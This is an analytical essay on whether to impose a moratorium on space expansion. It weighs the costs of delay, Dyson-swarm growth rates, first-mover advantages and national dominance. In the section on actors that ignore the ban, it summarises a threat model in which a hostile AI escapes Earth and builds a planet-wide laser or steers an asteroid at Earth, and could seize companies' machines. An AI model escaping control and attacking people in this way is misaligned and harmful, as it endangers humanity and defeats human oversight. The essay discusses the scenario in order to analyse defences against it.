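A rough calculation shows how much harm delay could do if Skran's argument is right. Suppose the window has a 0.1% chance of closing each year and independent settlements need 200 years of work. The chance of finishing in time is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. A 30-year halt would lower it to 0.999²³⁰, or 79%, a serious loss if the alternative is extinction.

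But only a halt to all settlement would have that drawback. A ban on interstellar departures wouldn't delay a city on Mars. Under a cap of 190 gigawatts per owner, a Martian city of a million people could use 190 kilowatts per person, about 80 times the present world average. A ban on self-replicating industry would do more damage, because a settlement that can't rebuild its own machines will die when deliveries stop.

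Settlement could also create new dangers. The political scientist Daniel Deudney warns in *Dark Skies* that spacefaring societies could steer asteroids towards Earth. Gottlieb replies that the same technology can deflect them, and that interceptors based around the solar system could reach more asteroids, and sooner, than those launched from Earth. But large natural impacts are so rare that even a small chance of a deliberate one could outweigh this benefit. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2019) fears that people will take warnings like Deudney's too seriously and so delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

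### Wealth from space and the freedom to leave

In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed building large rotating habitats from lunar material. Their inhabitants would support themselves by building satellites that sent solar power to Earth. He predicted in 1974 that nearly all industry could leave Earth within a century if work began soon.

Skran updates this vision. He expects heavy industry to move to space first and large numbers of people much later, if at all. Factories and data centres in orbit could use solar power directly instead of having it beamed to the ground. Mining asteroids would also spare Earth the damage that mines cause. He concedes that metal burning off returning cargo might pollute the atmosphere badly enough to rule out large-scale deliveries.

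Gottlieb reports that the asteroid Davida is estimated to be worth more than $100 trillion, which exceeds the world's output in 2020. That estimate depends on current prices, which would collapse if so much metal were sold. Skran accepts that the price of platinum would fall, but argues that people would then find new uses for it, as they did for aluminium once it stopped being a luxury for royalty. Consumers could therefore benefit greatly even if miners earned only a small fraction of the estimated value.

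A moratorium aimed at very large industry would leave most of these projects alone and postpone the rest. Skran worries that the postponement would become permanent. He sees little chance that anyone will ever settle space unless companies soon win the legal right to mine, build and sell there. This is a good objection to a general ban on mining, which would destroy the businesses that later settlement depends on, but a weaker one to a rule that applies only above a threshold no company has reached.

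Freedom is a separate argument, because people might want to leave Earth even if it made them poorer. The religious and moral exiles Rendall describes would have almost nowhere to go on Earth, since governments already claim nearly all the land. But a freedom to leave does not obviously include a right to take a star system, or to launch machines that will take a thousand more. Gottlieb adds that conditions in space will severely limit everyday liberties, at least at first, so early emigrants might end up less free. A moratorium could let small groups settle nearby while limiting what they built, but that would still disappoint anyone who wanted to leave to escape rules made on Earth.

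### Actors that ignore the ban

A country that obeys a moratorium could lose to one that doesn't. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill acknowledges the same problem with slowing AI. If the United States slowed down, China could speed up and try to overtake it before anyone noticed. He replies that each side would probably find out quickly if the other sped up, so both could make their restraint depend on the other's, as in an iterated prisoner's dilemma. For example, if the United States kept to a yearly limit on new power stations, China could match it.

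Suppose that in each round a country gets *T* if it alone cheats, *R* if both sides show restraint and *P* if both cheat. If a single breach ends cooperation for good, restraint is worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least

(*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

If the payoff is 5 for cheating alone, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual cheating, a 50% chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation. If the payoff for cheating alone rises to 100, the chance must be 98%. The formula also applies only if the victim can still retaliate, so MacAskill's reply works only if inspectors can detect a breach while the cheater's lead is still small.

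A hostile AI would have even less reason to obey. An online post, *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, describes a world with several powerful AI systems, none of which controls the others. The friendly ones answer to governments or companies that don't want to settle space or aren't permitted to. A hostile one escapes from Earth and uses the resources it finds to build a laser with a beam wider than the planet, or steers a large asteroid at Earth. Defenders confined to Earth could neither stop the attack nor recover from it. The post concludes that defenders must use enough resources to defeat any weapon an enemy could build from what they leave unused.

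That standard would require an enormous expansion. If defenders can beat an enemy with *k* times their own resources, they need at least 1 ÷ (*k* + 1) of all available resources. Even if *k* were a million, they would need about a millionth of the Sun's output, or 20 million times humanity's energy use. Whoever controlled such a defence could threaten everyone else on Earth, which is what a moratorium is meant to prevent.

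The standard also assumes that the enemy can build undisturbed. A commenter suggests that defenders on Earth could wreck a thin, wide laser with a cheap projectile, and the post's author replies that the AI could build farther away. Finding the enemy early would therefore be more useful than matching everything it might build. This is a strong reason for a moratorium to permit jointly run telescopes and interceptors throughout the solar system, but it does little to justify letting every company expand freely, since a hostile AI could seize the companies' machines.

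### The cost of waiting to reach other stars

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the classic account of what is lost by delaying expansion. Stars give off energy that nobody uses. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. With lifetimes of about a century, every second of delay means that more than 10¹³ people never live. If computers could run human minds, that number would be about 10²⁹.

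Bostrom nevertheless concludes that people should prioritize safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance that humanity ever reaches the stars is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the expansion of space is carrying them away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. This limit shrinks by about one light-year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about

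3 × 1 ÷ (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or roughly one part in 5 billion. The region contains around 20 billion galaxies, so the annual loss is three or four of them. Slower craft can reach fewer galaxies but lose about the same fraction. Ord had already used this fraction in *The precipice* (2020) to reject "a grand strategy of haste".

A 30-year moratorium would put about 100 galaxies out of reach, or one in 180 million of those we could otherwise reach. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of them, and waiting 100 million years would lose 2%. These figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating as the standard model of cosmology predicts, and Ord warns that a different model could change them completely.

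On these figures, a 30-year delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good future by just one in 180 million. But the same arithmetic also supports the best argument against a moratorium. If a temporary ban has even a one-in-a-million chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss from that chance is about 180 times the loss from the 30-year delay. The fear of a permanent ban, which Hanson and Skran share, is therefore a much more serious objection than the loss of galaxies during a delay. Supporters of a moratorium can reply that a bad first allocation of the stars could also be permanent, and that the chance of one is probably much higher than one in a million.

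All of this assumes that humanity has a long future. Thorstad calculates that if the risk of extinction stayed at 20% per century, the expected value of the future would be only four times that of the present century. Humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching another galaxy. At that level of risk, if space could start providing a steady benefit today, a 30-year delay would lose about 6.5% of the total expected benefit.

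### A lower ceiling inside the solar system

A limit on industry around the Sun has a different drawback, which is that it lowers the ceiling on growth. MacAskill argues that if countries agreed not to seize space resources in the near term, very rapid industrial growth would stop at a level about nine orders of magnitude lower, since industry would have only Earth's share of the sunlight. He presents this as an advantage because he wants to slow such growth. The lower ceiling wouldn't constrain industry on Earth until it had grown several thousand-fold and come close to that ceiling.

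Most of the benefits would also still be available after the wait. The asteroids will still be there in 30 years, with the same metal in them. The exception is sunlight, which can't be collected once it has left the solar system. In 30 years the Sun emits as much energy as humanity would use in 600 trillion years at its present rate. But the Sun should keep shining much as it does now for about 5 billion years, so the loss would be only about one part in 170 million of that output. The actual loss would be smaller still, because nobody could build a complete Dyson swarm on the first day.

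Ord gives another reason not to worry much about lost starlight. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. Nobody knows how to build a power source that uses this energy, but if a future civilisation learned to, the starlight it had missed would hardly matter.

### Who would bear the costs

A delay of a few decades might matter to people alive today, even though it would barely affect future generations. Bostrom considers the view that morality concerns only people who exist now or will come to exist, so that nobody loses anything by never being born. On that view, speed matters much more, because people who die before advanced technology arrives miss all of its benefits. About 60 million people die each year, so nearly 2 billion would die during a 30-year moratorium. Whether the moratorium harmed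 them would depend on what it delayed. Life-extending medicine depends far more on research than on asteroid resources, and a moratorium on expansion would not restrict research on Earth.

The table compares the costs if each limit lasted 30 years.

| Limit | Lost for ever | Postponed | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No departures to other stars | About 100 of 20 billion galaxies | Settlement of other star systems | People who want to leave |
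| No self-replicating machines in space | Sunlight that their collectors would have captured | Self-sufficient settlements and cheap heavy industry | Settlers, who would stay dependent on Earth |
| No more than 190 gigawatts per owner | Sunlight that larger owners would have captured | Very large power and computing projects | The leading country or company, and its customers |
| No exclusive claims | Very little | Mines that investors won't fund without secure rights | Mining companies and their investors |

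Whichever country was ahead would lose the most under the power cap. That is the cap's purpose, but it also gives that country, whose agreement matters most, the strongest reason to refuse.

### Protecting Earth's surroundings instead

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose preserving Earth and its vicinity for humans and other existing life, and rearranging the rest of the reachable universe to contain as much moral value as possible. Depending on what people value, that might mean filling it with happy minds or with thriving ecosystems. A ban on departures would instead leave distant space untouched while people used what was nearby.

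They intend this as a compromise between people who want to keep the world roughly as it is and people who would replace everything, including humans, with something better. Neither side would have to give up much. The protected zone could be the solar system or even the whole Milky Way, which is one of about 20 billion reachable galaxies. Measured in galaxies, preserving the Milky Way for ever would lose about as much as delaying expansion by three or four months.

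Baum and Owe's compromise would spare Earth and rearrange everything else. They think the case for it is strong but not definitive. Someone who cared only about maximising value would see no reason to spare Earth, while people who value untouched nature would object to rearranging the rest.

If the protected zone covered the solar system, the proposal would prohibit a Dyson swarm around the Sun but permit seed probes, whereas a ban on departures would do the opposite. The proposal could both protect the solar system and allow expansion beyond it, since a few slow probes could leave without a swarm to power them. But it doesn't settle who would choose what to build in other galaxies. If the first country to launch made that choice alone, it would be expanding unilaterally on the largest possible scale, so people would need to agree on the choice before any probes left.

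## How fast an industry around the Sun could grow, and what a head start is worth

A moratorium has to take effect before one actor's industry in space becomes too large for others to restrain, so its designers need to know how quickly such an industry could grow. The best-known estimate comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens. They argued that a civilisation not far ahead of ours could send probes to every galaxy within reach. The launches would need a Dyson swarm, and they estimated that automated machines could build a complete one out of the planet Mercury in about three decades.

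### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm consists of thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Catching all the Sun's light at Mercury's distance would take 4.2 × 10²² square metres of mirror. Half of Mercury's mass would provide 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. These power machines that dig up rock and throw it into space, where factories turn it into mirrors. The mirrors send energy back to Mercury, so the machines can dig faster. The paper assumes that a third of the sunlight reaches Mercury as useful power. A tenth of that power lifts rock, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram, and the rest is used for refining or lost. Turning rock into working mirrors in the right orbit takes five years. On these assumptions, the machines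 would use up the planet in 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass would leave in the last four years.

Growth is this fast because the mirrors repay their energy so quickly. By the paper's figures, a square metre of mirror supplies about 3,000 watts, and making another takes about 700 megajoules. The mirror therefore repays its own energy cost in less than three days and could pay for about 136 more mirrors in a year, though these would start work only five years later. In general, if each unit of capacity makes *p* new units a year, and each new unit starts work after *D* years, the industry settles into a doubling time *T* that satisfies

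*p* = (ln 2 ÷ *T*) × 2^(*D* ÷ *T*)

With *p* = 136 and *D* = 5, the doubling time is about eight months. Stone wrongly describes the five-year build time as essentially the doubling time. Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm requires about 55 doublings, which would take 275 years at five years each. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, they take about 36 years, including the five years needed to finish the last collectors.

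The model's weakest assumption is that only energy and the five-year delay limit growth. It budgets energy for refining, but no time or material for building the mines, launchers and factories. In the last four years, the machines would have to handle an average of 2.6 trillion tonnes of rock per second. Shubov estimates in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) that most industrial machines take a few days to produce their own mass in goods. If they take three days, handling that much rock would require about 7 × 10¹⁷ tonnes of machinery. Mercury has plenty of material for this, since it is only 0.2% of the planet's mass, but the machinery would have to multiply as fast as the mirrors. If a shortage of machinery limited each unit to making one new unit a year, the doubling time would rise to 2.6 years and a full swarm would take about 145 years.

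*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) shows how one part of an industry can limit the growth of the whole. Smith modelled a factory on Mars with an electromagnetic launcher that sends a mirror satellite into orbit every five seconds. With a single launcher, the swarm couldn't match the world's 2019 energy use within 125 years, however much of its power went into growth. If the owner added one launcher a year and put 90% of the power back into building, the swarm would reach that level in 47 years. Smith calls this exponential growth, but adding launchers at a fixed rate lets the number of satellites rise only with the square of time. An industry can keep doubling only if its launchers, and everything else it depends on, double too.

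### Launching probes from the finished swarm

Armstrong and Sandberg then calculated how long the swarm would need to supply the energy to send probes to every reachable galaxy. They assumed each probe would carry a 30-gram self-replicating payload and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. The table also gives their result for a 500-tonne payload, which they treat as an upper limit based on Freitas's 1980 design.

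| Braking rocket | Launch mass with a 30-gram payload | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies reached | Launch time, 30-gram payload | Launch time, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 760 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |
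| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 750 years |

The probes without rockets would suit only the most distant galaxies, where the expansion of the universe would do much of the braking.

The 30 grams is a guess inspired by acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and can grow into trees. The number of probes is just as uncertain, because a speck of dust could destroy one at these speeds. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that, at 99% of light speed, about 31 probes would have to be sent to each distant galaxy for one to arrive, and they round this up to 40. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it from 31 to about 700 trillion.

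The swarm would take decades to build, but if a light payload does work, the launches would then take only hours. Anyone who hoped to prevent them would have to act while the swarm was still growing.

### Stone's version with asteroids

Stone has rebuilt the model with asteroid mining because he thinks people are unlikely to take Mercury apart. He has also tried placing the collectors much closer to the Sun, accounting for refining, and shortening the build time, which he suspects could be days or weeks. He expects a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years.

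He has not published the model. He is still working on it, and he worries about the consequences of showing that swarms are easier to build than people thought. He calls the range subjective, so it carries much less weight than a calculation others can check. The range implies a doubling time of four to thirteen months for a project that starts with one square kilometre of collectors.

In Stone's example, the collector area grows about 80-fold in the first four years of feedback and 150-fold in five. The doubling time therefore averages between seven and eight months over the first four years, then rises to more than a year in the fifth. Stone calculates from these figures that if one actor invested $500 million, a rival that started four years later would need to spend $40 billion to catch up.

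### Counting the doublings

Suppose an owner starts with 1,000 tonnes of collectors that weigh 0.1 kilograms per square metre. They cover ten square kilometres. At Earth's distance from the Sun, they intercept 13.6 gigawatts of sunlight and turn a fifth of it into 2.7 gigawatts of electricity. The number of doublings needed to reach any target is

log₂(target ÷ starting amount)

| Target | Doublings | Time if capacity doubles every 5 years | Every year | Every month |
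|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce as much electricity as all the energy humanity uses | 13 | 65 years | 13 years | 1 year 1 month |
| Produce as much electricity as the power of all sunlight striking Earth | 26 | 130 years | 26 years | 2 years 2 months |
| Intercept 0.1% of the Sun's light | 45 | 225 years | 45 years | 3 years 9 months |
| Intercept all of the Sun's light | 55 | 275 years | 55 years | 4 years 7 months |

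The last two rows list the light collected instead of the electricity produced, because collectors that convert only a fifth of the light could never produce as much electricity as the Sun's whole output. Producing electricity equal to 0.1% of that output would take 47 doublings.

Large errors in the starting point make little difference. An owner who began with one tonne instead of 1,000 would need only ten more doublings, and collectors ten times heavier would add three or four. Shubov uses a different method and gets a similar count, about 50 doublings between a first factory and a civilisation that fills the solar system. The doubling time matters far more, because it multiplies every entry in the table.

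Published estimates of the doubling time for mature automated industry cluster around a year. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, the physicist Damon Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how quickly the economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He gets a doubling time of roughly a year. *The industrial explosion* reaches about the same figure for robot factories that use current physical technology. NASA's 1980 lunar design also aimed for a year.

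Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles only about every three years, and that output can't rise much above this trend until new factories open. The most serious shortage is of high-precision gears, which would limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, or 30 times current output. Very capable AI could help remove such bottlenecks, but factories in space would lack the air, water and nearby suppliers that factories on Earth rely on. A doubling time of a year is therefore a reasonable guess for a mature space industry, while a month would require technology that nobody has shown to work.

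A swarm could eventually become a concern even without explosive growth. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that energy use growing by 15% a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity demand, would equal the Sun's entire output in about 200 years.

### The value of starting first

Suppose two owners start with identical machinery and double their capacity every *T* years, but one starts *L* years earlier. Once both have started, the leader is always larger by a factor of

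*R* = 2^(*L* ÷ *T*)

If both keep growing until they have used up everything, the leader ends with a share of

*R* ÷ (1 + *R*)

The table shows what a one-year lead is worth. The last column shows how much shorter the follower's doubling time would have to be than the leader's for the follower to catch up by the leader's 45th doubling.

| Doubling time | Leader's size relative to the follower | Leader's final share | Lead needed for a 90% share | Improvement the follower needs |
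|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 53% | 16 years | 0.4% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% | 3.2 years | 2% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% | 3.2 months | 27% |

The value of a head start depends on how many times capacity doubles during it, so an estimate of the lead in years means little without the doubling time. A one-year lead gives the leader about 15% more capacity than a rival growing at the same rate if capacity doubles every five years, but about 4,000 times as much if it doubles every month.

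The value of a head start depends heavily on the assumption that both owners grow at the same rate. With annual doubling, a follower whose machines copied themselves 2% faster would erase a one-year lead before either owner reached 0.1% of the Sun's output. Followers often improve on a leader's design, and they can avoid the leader's mistakes. But a leader with more factories and computing power might improve its own machines faster and widen the gap.

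A follower could also cancel the lead by starting with *R* times the leader's initial machinery. For a leader that started with 1,000 tonnes, that means 2,000 tonnes if capacity doubles every year, or about 4 million tonnes if it doubles every month. A large economy on Earth might afford the larger amount if launches were cheap, but it couldn't match the leader indefinitely from Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water after energy use had grown about 22,000-fold, which is only about 14 doublings.

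A commenter on Stone's post doubts that a long lead would arise, because any country able to build self-replicating industry in space could probably build it on Earth too, and its rivals would know that waiting a year could be fatal. Stone replies that a weaker country might put a huge share of its resources into space while stronger ones were busy competing on Earth. The commenter's argument is persuasive for rivals with the same technology, but less reassuring for countries that don't have it or companies whose governments won't let them start.

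The formula for the final share also assumes that the resources go to whoever reaches them first. If each owner had a reserved share, the leader would fill its own and stop, and the follower would catch up *L* years later, though the leader might do a lot of damage in the meantime.

### Heat, materials, shipping and imported parts

Heat makes Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for Mercury hard to believe. Lifting nearly the whole planet into space in four years would take an average of 1.4 × 10²² watts. If the launchers wasted a tenth of that as heat, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 4,300 kelvin, well above the boiling point of iron, to radiate it away. If the machines could tolerate no more than 1,000 kelvin, the job would take more than a thousand years. A much smaller swarm would avoid this problem. If its collectors weighed 0.1 kilograms per square metre and intercepted 0.1%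 of the Sun's light at Mercury's distance, a surface at 1,000 kelvin could shed the heat in about five years, even with all the refining done on the planet. Asteroids would be easier to cool, because they have far more surface for each tonne of rock.

Heat also limits how close collectors can get to the Sun. A complete swarm at Earth's distance would need about ten times the mass of the asteroid belt, even with collectors this light. Building it at a tenth of that distance would cut the mass a hundredfold. But *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) gives a temperature of 1,000 kelvin for a swarm at 0.09 times Earth's distance, and ordinary silicon cells fail at much lower temperatures. Mirrors could stay cooler because they absorb less light, though the engines at their focus would still need large radiators.

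**Energy** limits growth less. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* objects that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself until its panels have supplied enough energy to make the copy. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, the theoretical minimum energy needed to make most materials is between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. At 30 megajoules per kilogram, an industry that doubled every month would need about 8 watts per kilogram of its total mass. Today's spacecraft arrays produce roughly 100 watts per kilogram, so panels would have to make up only about 8% of that mass. Real factories use more energy than the theoretical minimum, but that minimum alone doesn't rule out monthly doubling.

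**Scarce elements** could slow growth more. Silicon cells commonly use around two grams of silver per square metre, and primitive asteroid rock contains only about 0.2 parts per million, so an owner would have to process about ten tonnes of rock for each square metre of collector. But copper can replace silver in solar cells, and Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors could be mostly iron. Binder likewise argues that scarcity of raw materials isn't a hard barrier to growth. Stone suspects the bottleneck might instead be a rare ingredient of onboard computers, or the argon that some spacecraft engines use as propellant.

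**Shipping** matters most when growth is fast. Cargo on a low-energy path from the middle of the asteroid belt to Earth's distance from the Sun takes about 15 months. If every new collector had to make that trip before it could power more production, then by the earlier formula the industry would have to produce its own mass every seven months to double every year, and every two minutes to double every month. An owner could avoid the trip by keeping the collectors beside the mines, where sunlight is about a seventh as strong.

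Shipping also delays rivals, because spacecraft can leave for Mars on an efficient path only about every 2.1 years. A competitor that missed one departure by a week could end up two years behind. Mercury is harder to reach. Smith notes that BepiColombo, which left Earth in 2018, was meant to take seven years and nine planetary flybys to enter orbit there.

Dependence on **imported parts** from Earth could stop a swarm long before it captured a noticeable fraction of sunlight, but not before it had outgrown the world's present energy supply. Shubov expects colonies to make almost all their machinery at first, but to keep getting the most complicated equipment from Earth. Suppose an industry doubles every year and imports 0.01% of the mass of its collectors. It would need about 350 tonnes of imports in the year its output matched humanity's energy use, which a few large rockets could deliver,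 and 7 trillion tonnes in the year it reached 0.1% of the Sun's output.

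## Whether the largest industry in space could dominate everyone else

A head start could leave one owner with most of the solar collectors around the Sun. This would matter for a moratorium only if the owner could use the energy to gain power over other people or to take whatever nobody yet owned.

### Stone's three stages

Stone divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, an actor could take control of Earth, probably through the most powerful AI or through self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Sun's energy, which an actor could control with a Dyson swarm and later by star lifting (removing material from the Sun to use as fuel). If this stage also ends without a winner, several powers compete for the Galaxy.

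He guesses that the first stage determines about 70% of the long-term future and the second about 30%, with almost nothing left for the third. He gives the third so little weight because he doubts that anyone could reach most of the Galaxy first once several actors each controlled vast amounts of solar energy. He bases these weights on his own judgement, without a model.

Stone expects work on a swarm to begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when very capable AI arrives. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus are more doubtful about an early start. By November 2025, 46 of them had given a 0.3% chance that a swarm will be under construction five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the work people do (will_aldred, *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?*, 2024). The forecast covers only those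 five years, so it counts against Stone's earliest dates more than against his weights.

### Why the Sun would come before the stars

Stone compares two actors who want as many stars as possible. One sends a seed probe to Alpha Centauri and plans to build a swarm there. The other builds a swarm around the Sun first and launches its probes afterwards. He thinks the second plan is better because it would cost less to start and would send probes across the Galaxy sooner. The first actor would have to use slow rockets or push its probe with a laser near home, and the second actor might use its swarm to block the beam. If the probe also needed the beam to brake, it would then fly past Alpha Centauri.

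He is probably right about speed. An owner could spend 20 years building collectors and still overtake a probe launched earlier at 10% of light speed, if the owner's probe travelled at half the speed of light and could brake.

Blocking a launch is harder than Stone suggests. A laser could finish pushing a light probe in a day, and a probe with its own brakes would never need the beam again. An owner whose swarm was still small on that day could do little to stop it. A swarm is therefore the better way to reach many stars, but it doesn't let its owner block every launch.

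A country could try to control access much earlier, by stopping others from leaving Earth. In a Forethought podcast from November 2026, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They ask whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space, and how rivals might fight back, for example by jamming or hacking. They also consider whether dominance in space could defeat nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

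Orbital debris is unlikely to close access to space. Moorhouse concludes in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) that even a fairly severe build-up from accidents would add very little to the cost of leaving Earth. Deliberate attempts to block launches with debris worry him somewhat more, but he thinks shielding could make them very hard to carry out, and that nobody could easily do it quickly or in secret. Debris would threaten satellites far more than departing spacecraft. Some satellites help governments verify arms control agreements, so debris would also weaken a moratorium that relied on similar monitoring.

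Within the solar system, an owner of solar collectors could shade a rival's by placing its own closer to the Sun. Stone expects this to start a race toward the Sun, which would end only when the collectors melted or became too expensive to cool. The owner with the most heat-resistant design might then win.

But shading works only on an enormous scale. A shield closer to the Sun would orbit faster than the rival's collectors and soon drift out of line, so the owner would need a complete ring. At a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, a ring that hid the whole Sun from a rival at Earth's distance would be about 1.25 million kilometres wide and would intercept about 4% of all sunlight. The rival could avoid most of the shade by tilting its orbit. At 30 degrees to the ring, its collectors would be partly or fully shaded for only about a tenth of each orbit.

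An owner with such a ring would already be intercepting hundreds of billions of times as much power as humanity uses. Shading could help the owner finish off a rival, but it would have to gain its lead some other way.

### Growth that speeds up with size

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson describes two ways a country could gain that lead. Neither requires aggression, and the first doesn't require space.

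Economies today grow roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson expects growth to speed up once machines can do both mental and physical work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. He illustrates this with

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate is always proportional to its size, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

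Suppose the world splits into two blocs that don't trade or share technology, and both follow this equation with the same *k*. The table shows how the larger bloc's share of world output would rise.

| Larger bloc's starting share | After it has grown 10-fold | After it has grown 100-fold | After it has grown 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |

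A bloc that started with 60% would grow a thousandfold before the other bloc had tripled. The equation can't hold forever, since it implies infinite output at a finite date. But a hundredfold increase takes less than seven doublings, so one side would become dominant even if the equation held only briefly.

The assumption that the blocs don't trade matters because countries that trade help each other to grow, so a country's prospects depend on the size of its whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, everyone else could form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies.

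He thinks the leader in AI could come to produce more than half of the world's output on its own. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and an eightfold rise in the ratio of US output to everyone else's would raise the US share from 25% to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, least of all advanced chips, so leaving the world market would be expensive. Davidson doesn't think the expense would stop a determined leader. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, their shares of world output would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in less than two years. A gradual separation would cost less.

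Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Others can copy what the leader has to invent, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. AI is also most valuable when it works with factories, materials and people, most of which are outside the United States. If American AI told German workers how to build better robots in German factories, the first self-replicating robots might be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. He thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if the country and its allies extended their controls on AI chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states.

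A commenter on Davidson's essay replies that people copy technology at human speed. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster, a rival that took a year to copy a product would end up a century behind at today's pace of research. Davidson answers that AI would speed up copying too, and that existing companies would have bargaining power. For example, chipmakers can't easily replace the machines made by the Dutch firm ASML, so it could demand a large share of the profits or wait a few months and deal with the leader's rival. But he accepts that followers might not be able to overcome a six-month gap in AI. His case for dominance is therefore strong only if the leader keeps its best AI to itself and everyone else's is much worse.

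A majority might also hesitate to set a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 cut off the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. This gives small countries good reason to be wary of joining such a bloc, but Davidson points out that it wouldn't worry a country acting alone if its government could stop its regions from breaking away.

A moratorium would also apply to companies. Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. He supposes that it has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company would need nine doublings to overtake the rest of the world, so if its monopoly lasted only nine more months, its capital would have to double every month. He calls this plausible but unlikely, partly because the company's own government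 would have strong reasons to intervene.

### When space resources would create dominance

The second route is to seize resources that nobody owns, above all the sunlight that misses Earth. Davidson argues that this would make a country dominant only if there were a winner-takes-all dynamic, where a modest lead on Earth let it take nearly everything in space. Otherwise, a country with 60% of world output might be able to take only 60% of the solar system, leaving its share unchanged. He finds a winner-takes-all dynamic plausible but doesn't try to settle whether it exists.

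Space resources could make existing dominance permanent. Suppose better technology gave one country 90% of world output. Once it reached the limits of what technology could do, it would stop growing and other countries would catch up, but they couldn't if it had already taken 90% of the solar system.

Launch capacity might create a winner-takes-all dynamic. If the United States had 99% of it and every country sent as much machinery as it could, American owners would start with 99 times as much as everyone else combined, although their country produces only a quarter of world output. If everyone's stock of machinery then grew at the same rate, that ratio would last until unclaimed material or sunlight ran out. The Forethought podcast lists other possible advantages for whoever goes first, including access to scarce orbits, more chances to improve each design, and less need to launch material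 from Earth. An early start could have as large an effect as a launch monopoly if industry in space doubled every month, but a much smaller one if it doubled every few years.

The 99% is a forecast, and other countries are trying to prevent that outcome. *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that China is able and willing to invest enough to compete internationally. *Strategic Trajectories*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes how China is extending its human spaceflight from low Earth orbit to the Moon.

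Industry around the Sun would be the decisive step, whether space resources created the lead or only made it permanent. A ban that covered only interstellar launches would permit that industry.

### Turning energy into control

Stone writes that a leader with about five times its rival's energy could destroy the rival, perhaps with lasers or missiles, but he admits it's unclear exactly how. The leader could more plausibly gain power over its rival by using the energy to run computers.

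In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman notes that a human brain runs on 20 watts and suggests that an Nvidia H100 chip, which uses up to 700 watts, may do a comparable amount of computing. An owner whose collectors supplied as much energy as humanity uses, all of it for computing, could run the equivalent of about 27 billion brains on such chips, or nearly a trillion if the chips were as efficient as the brain. It could use this computing power for weapons, persuasion or better factories.

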